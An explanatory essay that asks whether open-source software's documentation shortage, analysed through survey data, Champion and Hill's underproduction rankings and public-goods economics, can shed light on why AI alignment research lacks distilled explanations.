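# Why open-source software lacks documentation, and what that suggests for explaining alignment research

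## What are software documentation and research distillation, and why compare them?

Open-source software has a licence that allows anyone to inspect, use, modify and redistribute its source code. It usually costs nothing, and most other software depends on it. *Building a Method* (Domenech Burin, 2026), an account of how Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency evaluates the open-source work it pays for, cites an estimate that open-source code makes up 70 to 90 percent of any software stack. Small groups, and sometimes single people, maintain many open-source projects.

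Software documentation is the text people read to learn how to use a piece of software, decide whether to choose it, or find out how to contribute to it. Many people who write and use open-source software consider its documentation poor. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people want, have a similar complaint: too few people rework existing results so that others can understand them. They call this work distillation. (Engineers also use the word for training one AI model on another's outputs, which is unrelated.) If the two problems have the same cause, alignment researchers may be able to learn from open-source projects, which have tried many ways of getting documentation written.

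### How an open-source project works

According to Open Source Guides' *Why contribute to open source?*, a typical project has an author who started it, maintainers who steer it, contributors who have added something to it, and a community of people who mostly use it. Maintainers decide what goes into the project and keep it working. Anyone else who wants a change copies the project's files, edits the copy and submits a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edits into the original. Reviewers comment on it, and the maintainers then accept it, ask for changes or refuse it. Sometimes nobody replies.

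NumPy, for example, is a library, or collection of reusable code, that gives Python programmers fast ways to work with large grids of numbers. A pull request to NumPy must pass automated tests and be approved by at least one core team member. The project reviews documentation the same way as code, according to NumPy's *Google Season of Docs 2021 Project Ideas*, a list of writing jobs for a Google programme that funds technical writers.

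Nobody assigns most of this work. Open Source Guides advise newcomers to start with software they already use and to act on anything that seems wrong to them, so volunteers tend to do the jobs that appeal to them and leave the rest. Reviewers are scarce. NumPy has more than 250 open pull requests, and it limits how many each outsider can have under review at once.

Calling open-source work "volunteer" is a simplification. Volunteers maintained NumPy for many years, but as more people came to rely on it, the project began to look for grants and sponsors. Governments have also started to pay. Domenech Burin puts the German agency's main fund at €39 million for more than 110 projects since 2022, with contracts covering new features, bug backlogs, security guidelines and community work.

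### Kinds of documentation

NumPy sorts its documentation into four kinds, following a scheme by the writer Daniele Procida. A tutorial is a lesson that a beginner works through from start to finish. In *NEP 44*, the plan for restructuring NumPy's documentation, Gommers, Mendonça and Lee (2020) suggested a tutorial in which readers fit a curve to decades of atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements. A how-to guide sets out the steps of a single task, such as saving data to a file, for someone who already knows what they want to do. An explanation covers a concept, such as the difference between a copy of a grid of numbers and a "view" that shares the original's data. A reference page lists one function's inputs, its options and what it returns. Programmers write reference pages as structured comments inside the code, and a tool turns those comments into web pages.

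Most projects also have a README, the first file a visitor sees, which explains what the software is for and how to get started. Some add a file of instructions for would-be contributors. In a small project, the README may be the only documentation. For *The Types, Roles, and Practices of Documentation* (Geiger, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2018), two ethnographers and two open-source contributors interviewed eleven people, most of them around a week-long event for writing documentation. One programmer described this kind of README as "a mix of everything", and another interviewee compared tutorials to a textbook and reference pages to a dictionary. Many of the interviewees doubted that error messages and question-and-answer sites counted as documentation, though people learn a great deal from both.

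A complaint about "the docs" can refer to any of these kinds of documentation, and a project can be strong in one and weak in another. In 2020 Gommers and colleagues found that NumPy had a reference entry for every function, few how-to guides and much room for better tutorials. According to the project's current guide for documentation writers, the reference is mostly complete, though short of examples, and NumPy lacks "docs with broader scope". A likely reason is that the maintainers require anyone who adds a feature to supply its reference page with the code, but leave tutorials and how-to guides to whoever cares to propose one. They can easily hold up a new function until its reference page exists, but no particular code change makes anyone responsible for a beginner's tutorial. NumPy is a large, well-organised library and can't represent all the others, but it does suggest that any shortage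 lies more in some kinds of documentation than in others.

### Public goods and free riding

Economists call a good public if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily shut people out of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Sally's enjoyment of a Bruckner symphony does not reduce Bob's, and if Bob pays for a streetlight, he cannot stop his neighbour from walking in its light. A grain of rice fails both tests. A film in a cinema fails only the second, since the cinema can turn people away. Exclusion need not be impossible, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) requires only that it be prohibitively costly or impractical.

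A tutorial on an open website meets both conditions for a public good. Open-source code does too, because of its licence, so being a public good cannot by itself explain why documentation fares worse than code. Scientific ideas are also usually public goods unless a patent protects them, but a distilled version of an idea becomes one only once its author posts it openly. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, whose essay *Research Debt* (2017) is the main source for the idea of distillation, remark that some people have a much better-developed version of an idea than the one they have shared.

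Free riding means benefiting from a public good without contributing to it. Open-source licences allow anyone to use the software without giving anything back, and free riding is normal in any popular project. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026), a formal study of cooperation in teams, gives an open-source example in which millions of people download the software while a small fraction contributes code, documentation or bug reports. The term is sometimes a criticism, and Domenech Burin notes growing concern about companies that profit from volunteers' labour.

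Free riding is harmless if the few who contribute produce enough, but the temptation to leave the work to others can reduce how much gets done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes groups that fail to get the good at all from groups that get it inefficiently because some members hold back. Open-source documentation exists, so if free riding damages it, the result must be too little documentation.

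### Distillation and research debt

Alignment research includes training language models on people's judgements of their answers, working out what computations happen inside a neural network, and making mathematical arguments about how an advanced system might come to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers commonly post papers on the preprint server arXiv without waiting for peer review, a practice that *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists among the difficulties of surveying the field. They also write long posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, and AI companies publish their own reports, data and code. The reference list of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), for example, includes preprints, an Alignment Forum post on three ways of framing misalignment, and a code repository from the AI company Anthropic.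 A newcomer therefore cannot start with a few textbooks or journals.

The Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page defines distillation as taking a complex subject and making it easier to understand. The posts collected there include a review of the key claims, theorems and criticisms of a theory about natural abstractions, an in-depth explanation of a single researcher's plan for alignment, summaries of an introductory course, and an annotated list of one expert's favourite papers on the inner workings of neural networks. Some of these resemble NumPy's explanations, and others are closer to a guide for someone deciding what to read. The nearest equivalent of a reference page is probably the original paper, which is exact and detailed but hard to follow for anyone who does not already know the subject.

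Olah and Carter call the lack of such work research debt. Getting an idea across takes effort, which they call interpretive labor, and the less of it the explainer does, the more each reader has to do. Research debt is the interpretive labor that a field has left undone. They describe four forms of it, which the Alignment Forum page quotes in full. Poor exposition means that no good explanation of an important idea exists. Undigested ideas are ones that nobody has yet found the right analogies and language for. Bad abstractions and notation are early choices that remain in use after people have found them awkward, such as the convention that an object with extra electrons is negatively charged. Noise is the mass of papers that nobody can easily filter or summarise.

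Only poor exposition looks like missing documentation in the ordinary sense. A distiller has to change an idea to digest it or repair its notation, and Olah and Carter think this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. Documentation is closer to this work than it might seem, because writing for users can expose a bad design, much as failing to explain an idea can show that the idea is muddled. One programmer whom Geiger and colleagues interviewed wrote documentation partly to check that a piece of software was pleasant to use and that they understood when it worked and when it did not.

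### The comparison as a chain of claims

Olah and Carter drew the link to software themselves. They borrowed the word "debt" from programmers, who speak of technical debt when they write code in a way that is quicker now and causes trouble later, and they likened young ideas to early prototypes in engineering. Their parallel is between unexplained research and hastily written code, however. They did not compare distillers with the people who write documentation, and nobody appears to have developed that comparison at length. The argument for it has to be pieced together from separate literatures, and it goes like this:

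1. A tutorial and a distilled paper can each help a large number of readers at once.
2. Each costs its author a good deal of time.
3. The author gets back only a small part of what the readers gain.
4. Authors therefore produce less of both than would be best for everyone together.
5. Measures that get more documentation written may therefore get more distillation written too.

The claim about readers is nearly true by definition, and few people who have tried either kind of writing would dispute the claim about time. What the author gets back is much less certain. One maintainer told Geiger and colleagues that documentation was mainly useful as a personal reminder of how the software worked. Others improved theirs to attract users. If authors benefit enough in these ways, they will write without help, and free riding explains less than it first seems to.

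The last step is the weakest, because two shortages can look alike but have different causes. Paying for a writer helps a project that has nobody to write, but it helps much less if the maintainers have no time to review the writer's work. Similarly, a grant will not produce a good explanation of a theory that only three people understand unless one of them takes part.

### Two meanings of "too little"

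When people say that there is too little documentation, they may mean that users are dissatisfied with what they find. Surveys measure this dissatisfaction, and many contributors report it. People may instead mean that more work on documentation would save users more than it cost, which is what economists mean when they call a good undersupplied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a public good is worth producing if the total amount people would give up to have it exceeds its cost.

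The two meanings can differ widely. Suppose a tutorial takes forty hours to write and saves each reader half an hour. With eighty readers, it saves as much time as it took to write, and with eight thousand it saves a hundred times as much. With ten readers it saves five hours, a net loss of thirty-five, even though those ten may have had good reason to complain about the lack of a tutorial. The saving should also be measured against whatever readers would have used otherwise. Someone who already has a good unofficial NumPy tutorial gains little from an official one, while someone who has landed on an outdated tutorial gains much more. Gommers and colleagues wanted up-to-date official documentation partly because a search could lead beginners to outdated pages first.

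Complaints can also understate the problem, because the people whom poor documentation hurts most may never complain. An interviewee of Geiger and colleagues guessed that a new user gives unfamiliar software about five minutes before moving on, and another had abandoned a statistics project because none of its few examples resembled the task at hand. Users like these are unlikely to appear in a survey of a project's contributors. Readers of research may be even less likely to complain. Olah and Carter argue that readers have grown so used to mediocre explanations that they take them for the best anyone could do, and a reader who believes that has no reason to ask for better ones.

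## How strong is the evidence that open-source projects lack documentation?

People who call open-source documentation poor usually cite a survey by GitHub, a website where many open-source projects store their code and discuss changes to it. In 2017 GitHub asked visitors to these projects about their experiences, and 93 percent had come across what GitHub (2017) described as incomplete or outdated documentation, a problem it called pervasive. The survey was large and GitHub chose most of its respondents at random, which is rare in this subject. But the 93 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, mainly because of how GitHub worded the question.

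### What GitHub asked

For eleven days in March 2017, GitHub invited a small share of visitors to open-source projects on its site to take the survey. Visitors qualified if they looked at three projects, or clicked three times within one project, in half an hour (GitHub, 2024). About 5,500 people from more than 3,800 projects responded. GitHub also invited communities that keep their code elsewhere, but it left their responses, just over 500, out of its headline results.

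GitHub's survey reached people whom a survey of contributors would have missed. Geiger's *Summary Analysis of the 2017 GitHub Open Source Survey* (2017) reports that more than a quarter of respondents did not take part in developing open-source software at all. But someone who opened one page, found it baffling and left would not have qualified for the survey, so GitHub probably missed many of the users who give up on a project within minutes.

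GitHub's questionnaire asked people whether they had "ever observed" each of six things in an open-source project, including "documentation that is incomplete or difficult to understand". They could answer only yes or no. GitHub added the word "outdated" when it summarised the results, so the 93 percent figure is not evidence of how often documentation falls behind the code. The Next Web's *Free software is suffering because coders don’t know how to write documentation* (2017) reported that 93 percent of people were "frustrated" by documentation, but GitHub had not asked how anyone felt about it.

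The bigger difficulty is that the question asks whether developers have ever encountered poor documentation. Suppose only one project in ten has poor documentation, and a developer has looked at twenty-five projects picked at random. The chance that all twenty-five were well documented is 0.9^25, or about 7 percent, so 93 percent of such developers would answer yes. If half of all projects had poor documentation, a developer would need to look at only four to have about the same chance of finding a bad one. GitHub's figure is consistent with both cases. It shows that nearly everyone active in open source has encountered bad documentation at least once, but not whether bad documentation is normal or occasional.

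The question was optional, and the people who skipped it add some uncertainty. In Geiger's counts, which include respondents from outside GitHub, 3,559 of the 3,822 people who answered said yes, and about 2,200 gave no answer. If none of those 2,200 had ever seen poor documentation, which is very unlikely, the share would fall from 93 to 59 percent, the lowest it could be.

The other five items on the list make a better comparison, because the same people were asked about all six in the same way. Seventy-nine percent had seen contributions or questions go unanswered, 58 percent had seen dismissive replies, 48 percent conflict between contributors, 32 percent contributions rejected without explanation, and 17 percent language that made them feel unwelcome. Poor documentation was the most widely observed problem by a clear margin. Part of that margin probably comes from exposure, since anyone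 who tries to use a project reads its documentation, while only those who follow its discussions see a question go unanswered. All six items also came under the heading of harassment and inclusiveness. GitHub did not ask about bugs, missing features or difficult installation, so the survey can't show whether documentation is the worst problem in open source.

### Who writes documentation

GitHub's other well-known figure, that 60 percent of contributors rarely or never contribute documentation, is easier to interpret because GitHub asked contributors how often they did each of six kinds of work. The percentages below are calculated from Geiger's counts, which include respondents from outside GitHub, so the figure for documentation is 58 percent, not 60.

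| Kind of work | Frequently | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting bugs | 27% | 22% |
| Contributing code | 29% | 37% |
| Suggesting features | 14% | 45% |
| Maintaining a project | 25% | 52% |
| Contributing documentation | 12% | 58% |
| Organising and administration | 7% | 82% |

Contributors are more than twice as likely to write code frequently as to write documentation frequently, though only 17 percent said they never write documentation. This is what we would expect if people wrote documentation only when they had to, but a questionnaire like this doesn't record their reasons. Interviews with contributors are a better source for those.

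A low frequency of documentation work doesn't by itself show a shortage. Projects may need documentation less often than code, and one person writing tutorials can serve a project with fifty programmers. Contributors who write reference entries as comments in their code may also have counted them as code. The question measures how many people write documentation and how often, but not how much they write or how good it is.

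### Do users value documentation?

GitHub's summary of its survey has the headline "Documentation is highly valued", but the evidence under it is about licences, an unusual kind of documentation. GitHub reported that 64 percent of respondents thought an open-source licence very important in deciding whether to use a project, and 67 percent in deciding whether to contribute to one. A licence is a legal text that usually comes ready-made, so a project doesn't need a technical writer to produce it.

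GitHub asked respondents to rate eight things when choosing software, including a licence, a code of conduct, a guide for contributors, active development and responsive maintainers. Tutorials, how-to guides and reference pages were not on the list, so the answers don't show how much people value being told how to use the software. The guide for contributors is the closest item to ordinary documentation. In Geiger's counts, 25 percent of those who answered called it very important when deciding whether to use a project, and another 39 percent called it somewhat important. When deciding whether to contribute, the figures were 38 and 44 percent, so people do want to be told how to join in.

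The same GitHub survey also asked whether open-source software is generally easier or harder to use than proprietary software, which companies sell without releasing its code. Only 20 percent said harder, 35 percent said easier and 45 percent saw no difference. If open-source documentation were much worse than proprietary documentation, more respondents might have said the software was harder to use. The respondents favored open source, since 73 percent said they always look for open-source options. Still, "open-source projects lack documentation" is often taken to mean that they lack it more than other software does, and nothing in GitHub's survey supports that comparison.

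### Surveys since 2017

GitHub repeated the survey in August 2024 and received 8,400 responses, according to *Seven years of open source* (2024). The revised questionnaire kept both documentation questions word for word and added others on AI and funding. GitHub's 2024 summary, however, covered security, AI tools, diversity and privacy, and gave no updated figure for either the 93 percent or the 60 percent, so both figures still date from 2017. GitHub's charts do show that respondents rated contributing guides and codes of conduct as more important than respondents had seven years earlier.

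A smaller survey by the chip maker Intel (2024) collected 666 responses between December 2023 and January 2024. In it, 41 percent of respondents named "documentation and onboarding" as a top challenge, second only to maintainer burnout at 45 percent. Nine in ten respondents had contributed to open-source projects, so the survey mostly reflects contributors' views. Intel's summary did not explain how it recruited them. Even a perfectly random sample of 666 would leave a margin of error of almost four percentage points on each figure, so the order of the top two is doubtful. The survey also combined documentation with onboarding, the process of helping newcomers start contributing, and a well-documented project can still have trouble with onboarding if its maintainers are too busy to answer newcomers.

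Intel's survey has an advantage over GitHub's because it compared documentation with other difficulties that projects face. Documentation was at or near the top of the list in both surveys, and they have different weaknesses, so the complaint is unlikely to come from the wording of a single question.

### Figures on what documentation is worth

Complaints would matter more if someone could show how much harm poor documentation does. Three often-repeated figures appear together in *Solving community problems with documentation*, a talk by Erin McKean of Google's Open Source Programs Office about the company's Season of Docs programme. All three figures come from companies that sell to developers.

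- GitHub's 2021 report on its own users, *State of the Octoverse*, put the gain in developers' productivity at about 50 percent when documentation is easy to find, both in open-source projects and inside companies.
- Tidelift, which sells support for open-source software, reported in 2019 that 72 percent of developers counted "established policies and documentation" as a key factor in choosing it.
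- DigitalOcean, which rents out computing over the internet, reported in 2018 that lack of documentation was the top reason developers gave for deciding against an open-source project.

Tidelift's figure has the same fault as Intel's, because it combines documentation with something else. The 72 percent would include a developer who cares about a project's security policy but never opens its tutorial. Tidelift also had a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells dependable open-source software and gains if buyers worry about projects without established policies.

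The DigitalOcean result is useful because it concerns a decision. Developers who reject a project for lack of documentation lose its benefits, and the project loses a user. However, their answers are recollections, and people may prefer to blame the documentation rather than admit that they didn't understand the software. The result agrees with what an interviewee told Geiger and colleagues about abandoning a statistics project with too few examples.

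GitHub's 50 percent is the only one of the three figures that estimates the size of the benefit, but it also needs the most caution. Developers who can find documentation easily may work in better-organised teams, on tidier code, with colleagues who answer questions. Unless those teams were otherwise similar to the rest, some of the gain comes from the organisation rather than the documentation. GitHub also earns money from tools that teams use to write and store documentation. The figure could still be right, but it is weak support for spending decisions.

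### Measuring neglect by comparing ranks

Surveys depend on what people notice and remember. Champion and Hill (2021), in *Underproduction*, instead tried to detect neglect from maintenance records. They studied software, not documentation, but their study is the most careful attempt to show that volunteers leave important work undone, and researchers could adapt its method to documentation.

Champion and Hill use the word "underproduction" for software whose quality ranks low relative to its importance. Their example is OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large part of the world's web traffic. In 2014 researchers announced a flaw in it, known as Heartbleed, that had exposed millions of health records. At the time, four core developers, all volunteers, maintained OpenSSL. Underproduction happens in open source because people pick their own tasks, and no price rises to draw them to the software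 that others need most.

Champion and Hill borrowed the idea from research that compared the quality of Wikipedia articles with how heavily people used them. If volunteers' effort matched readers' needs perfectly, the most-read article would be the best, the second most-read the second best, and so on. Nobody expected a perfect match, and Wikipedia departed from it substantially. The researchers used the perfect match as a baseline for finding the articles most in need of attention. Champion and Hill's version has five steps.

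1. Assemble a collection of comparable items. They took 21,902 packages from Debian, a version of the Linux operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of separate programs.
2. Choose a measure of quality. They used the speed at which Debian's maintainers resolve bugs, drawing on the full history of 461,656 bug reports. They rejected a simple count of bugs because popular packages attract more reports. OpenSSL itself had fewer reported bugs before Heartbleed than after it.
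3. Choose a measure of importance. Some Debian users volunteer to report which packages they have installed, and Champion and Hill counted installations on 201,484 such computers on a single day in July 2020.
4. Decide what good alignment would look like. They said that a package is aligned if it holds the same position in the ranking by quality as in the ranking by importance.
5. Measure how far each package departs from that.

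The second step takes some statistics, because many bugs are still open and the time needed to fix them is unknown. Leaving them out would flatter the worst packages. Champion and Hill therefore borrowed a model from medicine, where researchers estimate how a treatment affects survival while some of the patients are still alive. It has this form:

λ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(βx + q)

Here λ(t) is the rate at which bugs still open after time t are fixed, λ₀(t) is the rate common to all of Debian, βx adjusts for how serious the bug is, and q is the package's own contribution. The measure of quality is q, since a package with a high q fixes its bugs faster than other packages fix equally serious ones. About two-thirds of the packages had ten bugs or fewer, which is too few to judge them by, so their estimates rely more on the Debian-wide average. A package's own record gets more weight as its reports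 accumulate.

Champion and Hill then ranked the packages from 1, for the lowest quality or the fewest installations, up to 21,902. The underproduction factor U is the logarithm of one rank divided by the other:

U = log (importance rank ÷ quality rank)

A package with equal ranks scores zero, and a positive score suggests underproduction. A package that ranks 20,000th for importance and 2,000th for quality scores log 10, or about 2.3. If the ranks were swapped, it would score −2.3. The scale runs from about −10 to 10. Because the quality estimates are uncertain, Champion and Hill called a package underproduced only if its whole 95 percent range of plausible scores lay above zero. At least 4,327 packages passed that test, about a fifth of the total. Twelve of the thirty most underproduced packages belonged to the systems that draw windows and menus on the screen, and the worst was a program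 that manages a computer's power settings.

Champion and Hill checked the result by looking at how often someone other than a package's own maintainer had updated it, which Debian's members regard as a sign of trouble. Their model predicts an average of 0.05 such updates for a package with a score of zero and 0.5 for one with a score of 5. They point out that the check is not fully independent, because a popular package with slow repairs would attract outside help in any case.

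### What the ranking can and cannot establish

The two rankings order the same 21,902 packages, one by quality and one by importance. If one package ranks lower in quality than in importance, at least one other must rank higher, so some underproduction appears whenever the two orders differ, no matter how much work the volunteers do in total. Champion and Hill say that if all the software in a collection were neglected, their method would pick out the worst of it but could not show that the whole was in a bad state. The 4,327 underproduced packages are evidence that effort goes to the wrong places, but they don't show whether there is too little effort overall.

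Work going to the wrong packages calls for a different remedy from too little work overall. Champion and Hill (2024), in *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software*, looked for factors associated with underproduction in the 6,551 packages for which they had published estimates. Older software and older programming languages explained part of the underproduction. The researchers had expected underproduced packages to have fewer contributors, but these packages tended to have more. Having a declared team in charge made no measurable difference. These are correlations, and troubled packages may attract helpers, so the finding does not show that extra contributors do harm. It does weaken the assumption that neglected packages simply have too few contributors.

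The method isn't limited to code, and the earlier Wikipedia work it grew out of dealt with text that volunteers write for readers. Applying it to documentation would mean solving two problems that Champion and Hill could partly avoid.

Quality is harder to measure. Debian records when each bug was opened and closed, but there is no comparable record of whether a tutorial makes sense. The easiest substitute is the share of a library's functions that have a reference entry, but NumPy would score almost perfectly on that measure despite the gaps in its other documentation. Counting the questions that confused users post online would repeat the mistake of counting bugs, since popular software attracts more questions. Researchers could time how quickly maintainers fix reported faults in documentation, which would be closest to the original method, but few people report a tutorial that was never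 written. The most convincing test would give newcomers the same kind of task in each project and record how many finish and how long they take. This would be far too expensive for 21,902 packages, though perhaps not for a hundred.

Researchers would also need to be careful about how they measure a package's importance. Many packages are on millions of computers only because some other program requires them, and hardly anyone reads their documentation. The number of people who choose a package and work with it directly would be a better measure than the number of installations. Visits to a project's documentation depend partly on its quality, which researchers are trying to measure separately, because a confusing page can drive readers away or bring them back repeatedly.

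With those measures, a funder could find the popular projects with the worst documentation and send them a technical writer. That would be valuable, and Champion and Hill suggest a similar use of their own list by Debian's quality team. But ranking projects this way wouldn't show whether open-source projects in general should spend more time on documentation.

### Dissatisfaction or undersupply?

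The surveys are good evidence of "too little documentation" in one of its two senses, that people are dissatisfied with the documentation. Nearly all of GitHub's respondents had encountered documentation that was incomplete or hard to understand, Intel's ranked documentation among their top challenges, and DigitalOcean's gave a lack of it as a reason for rejecting software. The surveys also show that contributors work on documentation less often than on code. They don't show how many projects are affected, how badly, or whether proprietary software does any better.

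The economist's claim is that more work on documentation would save users more time than it took. None of these surveys compared the two, but GitHub's 50 percent figure allows a rough estimate. A developer who works 50 percent faster finishes an hour's work in forty minutes and saves twenty. If a tutorial took forty hours to write and produced the whole gain, it would save as much time as it took once its readers had done what used to be 120 hours of work. For a project with thirty regular users, that is four hours each.

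By those numbers, almost every project with a modest following should write more documentation, but they overstate the benefit. GitHub's figure compares having easy-to-find documentation with not having it, whereas maintainers deciding what to do next month are considering adding one page to what they have. A popular library's twentieth tutorial may save almost no time, even if its first saved thousands of hours.

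Even if the true gain were a tenth of GitHub's figure, a developer would save about three minutes in each hour, and the same forty-hour tutorial would save as much time as it took to write after about 840 hours of use. A library with ten thousand users reaches that total if each of them spends about five minutes with it. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that widely used projects without a basic tutorial or how-to guide have too little documentation, though this conclusion rests on arithmetic, not measurement. The same arithmetic gives much less support for that conclusion when a project has only a handful of users.

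## Why would free riding affect documentation more than code?

Free riding can explain poor documentation only if there is a reason it does so much less harm to code. Thousands of people would gain from a good tutorial, and each of them can leave the writing to somebody else. They can leave the programming to somebody else too, yet volunteers have written an enormous amount of open-source code. Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, asked why thousands of excellent programmers would contribute to a public good for nothing.

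The most likely reason is that programmers gain more from writing code than from explaining it. The economics of public goods explains why that would matter.

### How much will volunteers produce?

Work on a public good should ideally continue until one more hour's total benefit to everyone equals the value of that hour. Economists call this the Samuelson condition. Volunteers who consider only their own benefit stop sooner, when another hour of work would no longer save them an hour.

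Suppose that Ana and Ben use the same library. The first hour of work on its documentation would save Ana ten hours, the second would save her five, and hour h would save her 10/h hours. Ben would save half as much each time. Ana stops after ten hours, because an eleventh would save her less than an hour. Ben would have written for five hours if he had been alone, but an eleventh hour on top of Ana's ten would save him less than thirty minutes, so he writes nothing. The library gets ten hours of documentation work, although fifteen would have been best for the two of them together.

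If ninety-eight more people like Ben start using the library, the best amount of work rises to 505 hours, but Ana still does ten. Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that large groups fall further short of what would be best for them than small groups do. The example shows one way this can happen, since the keenest user decides how much documentation there is, however many others would benefit. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian later worked out a more general theory, in which people differ in wealth as well as in taste and several may contribute.

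By the same reasoning, grants can replace volunteer work instead of adding to it. If a grant pays someone else to do the first four hours of work, only six more are worth Ana's time, and the total is still ten. Real maintainers may not cut back hour for hour, but funders still get more documentation for their money by paying for pages that nobody would otherwise write.

Economists often study free riding with a simple game. *Analysis of a Dynamic Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Public Good Game* (Bogatov, 2018) examines a version in which four players each receive ten units of money every round and can put any of it into a common pot. At the start of the game, each unit in the pot pays 0.30 to every player, whoever contributed it, so it returns 1.20 to the group but only 0.30 to the giver. If all four players are selfish, they contribute nothing and end the round with ten units each, when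 they could have had twelve each by contributing everything. The players can also vote to raise the return. A selfish player gives nothing while a unit returns less than one to the giver, and everything once it returns more than one.

Bogatov reports twelve experiments in which Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames tested two claims about free riding. The strong claim was that voluntary giving would produce virtually no public goods, and the weak claim was that it would produce less than the best amount. Their results supported only the weak claim, which applies to code as well as to documentation.

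### Waiting for someone else to do it

Ana and Ben could each add a little to what the other had written, but often one contribution is enough. A project needs only one installation guide, for example. Economists call this situation the volunteer's dilemma.

Say that a page is worth v to each of N people and costs c to write, where c is less than v. Whoever writes the page gets v − c for certain. Whoever waits gets v if at least one of the others writes it, and nothing if they all wait too. If people expect someone else to write it, waiting is better, and if they expect nobody to, writing is better. Suppose everyone is alike and writes with the same probability p. They will settle at the p that makes the two choices equally good:

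v − c = v × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]

The v on each side cancels, which leaves (1 − p)^(N−1) = c/v. Each person therefore waits with probability (c/v)^(1/(N−1)). The page goes unwritten only if all N people wait, so the chance of that is:

P(nobody writes it) = (c/v)^(N/(N−1))

If writing the page takes effort equal to half of what the page is worth to each person, c/v is 0.5. With two people, each writes it half the time, and the page goes unwritten with probability 0.25. With ten people, each writes it only about 7 percent of the time, and the chance of having no page rises to about 0.46. That chance approaches 0.5 as more people join, so extra users make the page less likely to appear, but the effect levels off quickly.

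In real projects, people can see that a page is missing, say that they are working on it, or give up waiting after a year and write it themselves, so the dilemma probably delays pages more often than it leaves them permanently unwritten. It applies equally to missing functions, so it can explain a difference between code and documentation only if c/v differs between them. Many tutorials take far more effort to write than any single person's benefit justifies. Then c is greater than v, the formula no longer applies, and a group of selfish people never writes the tutorial.

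Johnson (2002), in *Open Source Software*, drops the assumption that everyone is alike. In his model, programmers who use a piece of software each decide whether to spend effort on an improvement that everyone will then have. In an early version described by Lerner and Tirole, each programmer knows their own costs and benefits but not other people's. A larger community has more members who might make the improvement, but each has more reason to wait for someone else to do it. Johnson showed that the chance of the improvement being made therefore need not rise with the number of developers.

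Johnson offered this as a possible explanation of why certain useful programs never get written, so the contrast between code and documentation is less sharp than it looks. People notice when a popular program has a bad manual, but they rarely notice that a program doesn't exist, and surveys don't ask them about missing software.

### A fix and a tutorial

The difference in private benefit could be large. In a hypothetical example, a programmer can spend 20 hours either fixing a bug that slows their own work or writing a tutorial. Fixing the bug would save them 30 hours. The tutorial would save them 1 hour, from occasionally looking something up in it, but it would also save 10,000 readers 15 minutes each, or 2,500 hours in total.

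Each hour spent on the fix returns an hour and a half to the programmer. Each hour spent on the tutorial returns about 125 hours to everyone combined, but only three minutes to the programmer. By the rule for Bogatov's selfish player, the programmer makes the fix and doesn't write the tutorial.

Real projects do seem to start with problems like this bug. Lerner and Tirole studied the origins of four of them, and in three the founder was trying to solve a problem at work. Brian Behlendorf ran the web server for *Wired* magazine's site and could not get the makers of his server software to respond to suggestions, so he and six other users began to collect each other's fixes, which became Apache. Larry Wall wrote the programming language Perl after his employer asked him to produce reports from two computers that he had to keep synchronised. Eric Allman wrote the email program Sendmail to deal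 with incompatible networks at Berkeley. The exception was Linux, which Linus Torvalds began out of curiosity. These cases show how someone can create a public good while solving a private problem, though Lerner and Tirole caution that their sample was small, and four famous successes cannot show how most projects begin.

A beginner's tutorial seldom solves a problem for its author, because anyone who knows enough to write it no longer needs it. Reference pages are more useful to their authors, who forget the exact inputs of a function they wrote last year and want to look them up. NumPy's nearly complete reference is consistent with this, though the project's rule about new functions would produce the same result.

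*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* gives a related result by the economist Bengt Holmström. In a team whose members share the output equally but each bear the burden of their own effort, purely selfish members all shirk. Code often breaks the assumption of equal sharing, since the person who fixes a bug may gain far more than the average user. Tutorials fit the assumption better, or break it in the opposite direction, since the author may gain less than the average reader. That paper says few people are willing to document code, but it doesn't measure this.

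The private benefit also depends on who the author is. A maintainer who wants the project to grow may gain a lot from writing a tutorial. If it brings in one contributor who does 20 hours of useful work, that makes up for the time spent writing it. Someone who contributes once and moves on gains nothing from the extra help.

### Why a little generosity is not enough

Selfishness can't be the whole explanation, because writing the tutorial in the example requires so little generosity. It takes 19 more hours of the programmer's time than it saves them, and it saves strangers 2,500 hours. A programmer would think the tutorial worth writing if they valued an hour of a stranger's time as much as about 27 seconds of their own, or 0.76 percent as much (19/2,500).

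Lerner and Tirole doubt that altruism explains open source, because many of the beneficiaries are well off, including some Fortune 500 companies, and it would be odd if programmers were much kinder than people in other industries. But this test is easy enough that programmers could pass it without being kinder.

*Open Collaboration for Innovation* (Levine and Prietula, 2014) cites experiments by Robert Kurzban and Daniel Houser that sorted people by how consistently they cooperated. About 13 percent were cooperators, 63 percent were reciprocators, 20 percent were free riders, and 4 percent were too inconsistent to classify. Levine and Prietula then simulated open projects with participants in those proportions. The projects performed well even though committed cooperators were a small minority, and participants did not need an immediate reward such as money, reputation or enjoyment. Performance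 collapsed only in populations made up of free riders. A simulation can't prove that real projects work this way, but this one weakens the idea that having many free riders is enough to stop documentation from being written.

A better explanation for why the programmer might still not write the tutorial is that they have only 20 hours to spare. Time spent on one task is time taken from another, which Lerner and Tirole call opportunity cost. They apply the idea to a programmer's paid work, but it also applies to the choice between two voluntary tasks.

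Suppose that the bug affects other people too, and fixing it would save them 2,000 hours. Let w be the value that the programmer puts on a stranger's hour, as a fraction of their own. The two tasks are then worth, in the programmer's own hours:

Fix: 30 − 20 + 2,000w

Tutorial: 1 − 20 + 2,500w

The programmer prefers the tutorial only if w is above 29/500, or 5.8 percent, which is more than seven times the generosity needed when no other task competed with the tutorial. At 5 percent, the fix is worth 110 hours to the programmer and the tutorial 106, so the programmer fixes the bug, even though the tutorial would have saved everyone together about 470 hours more.

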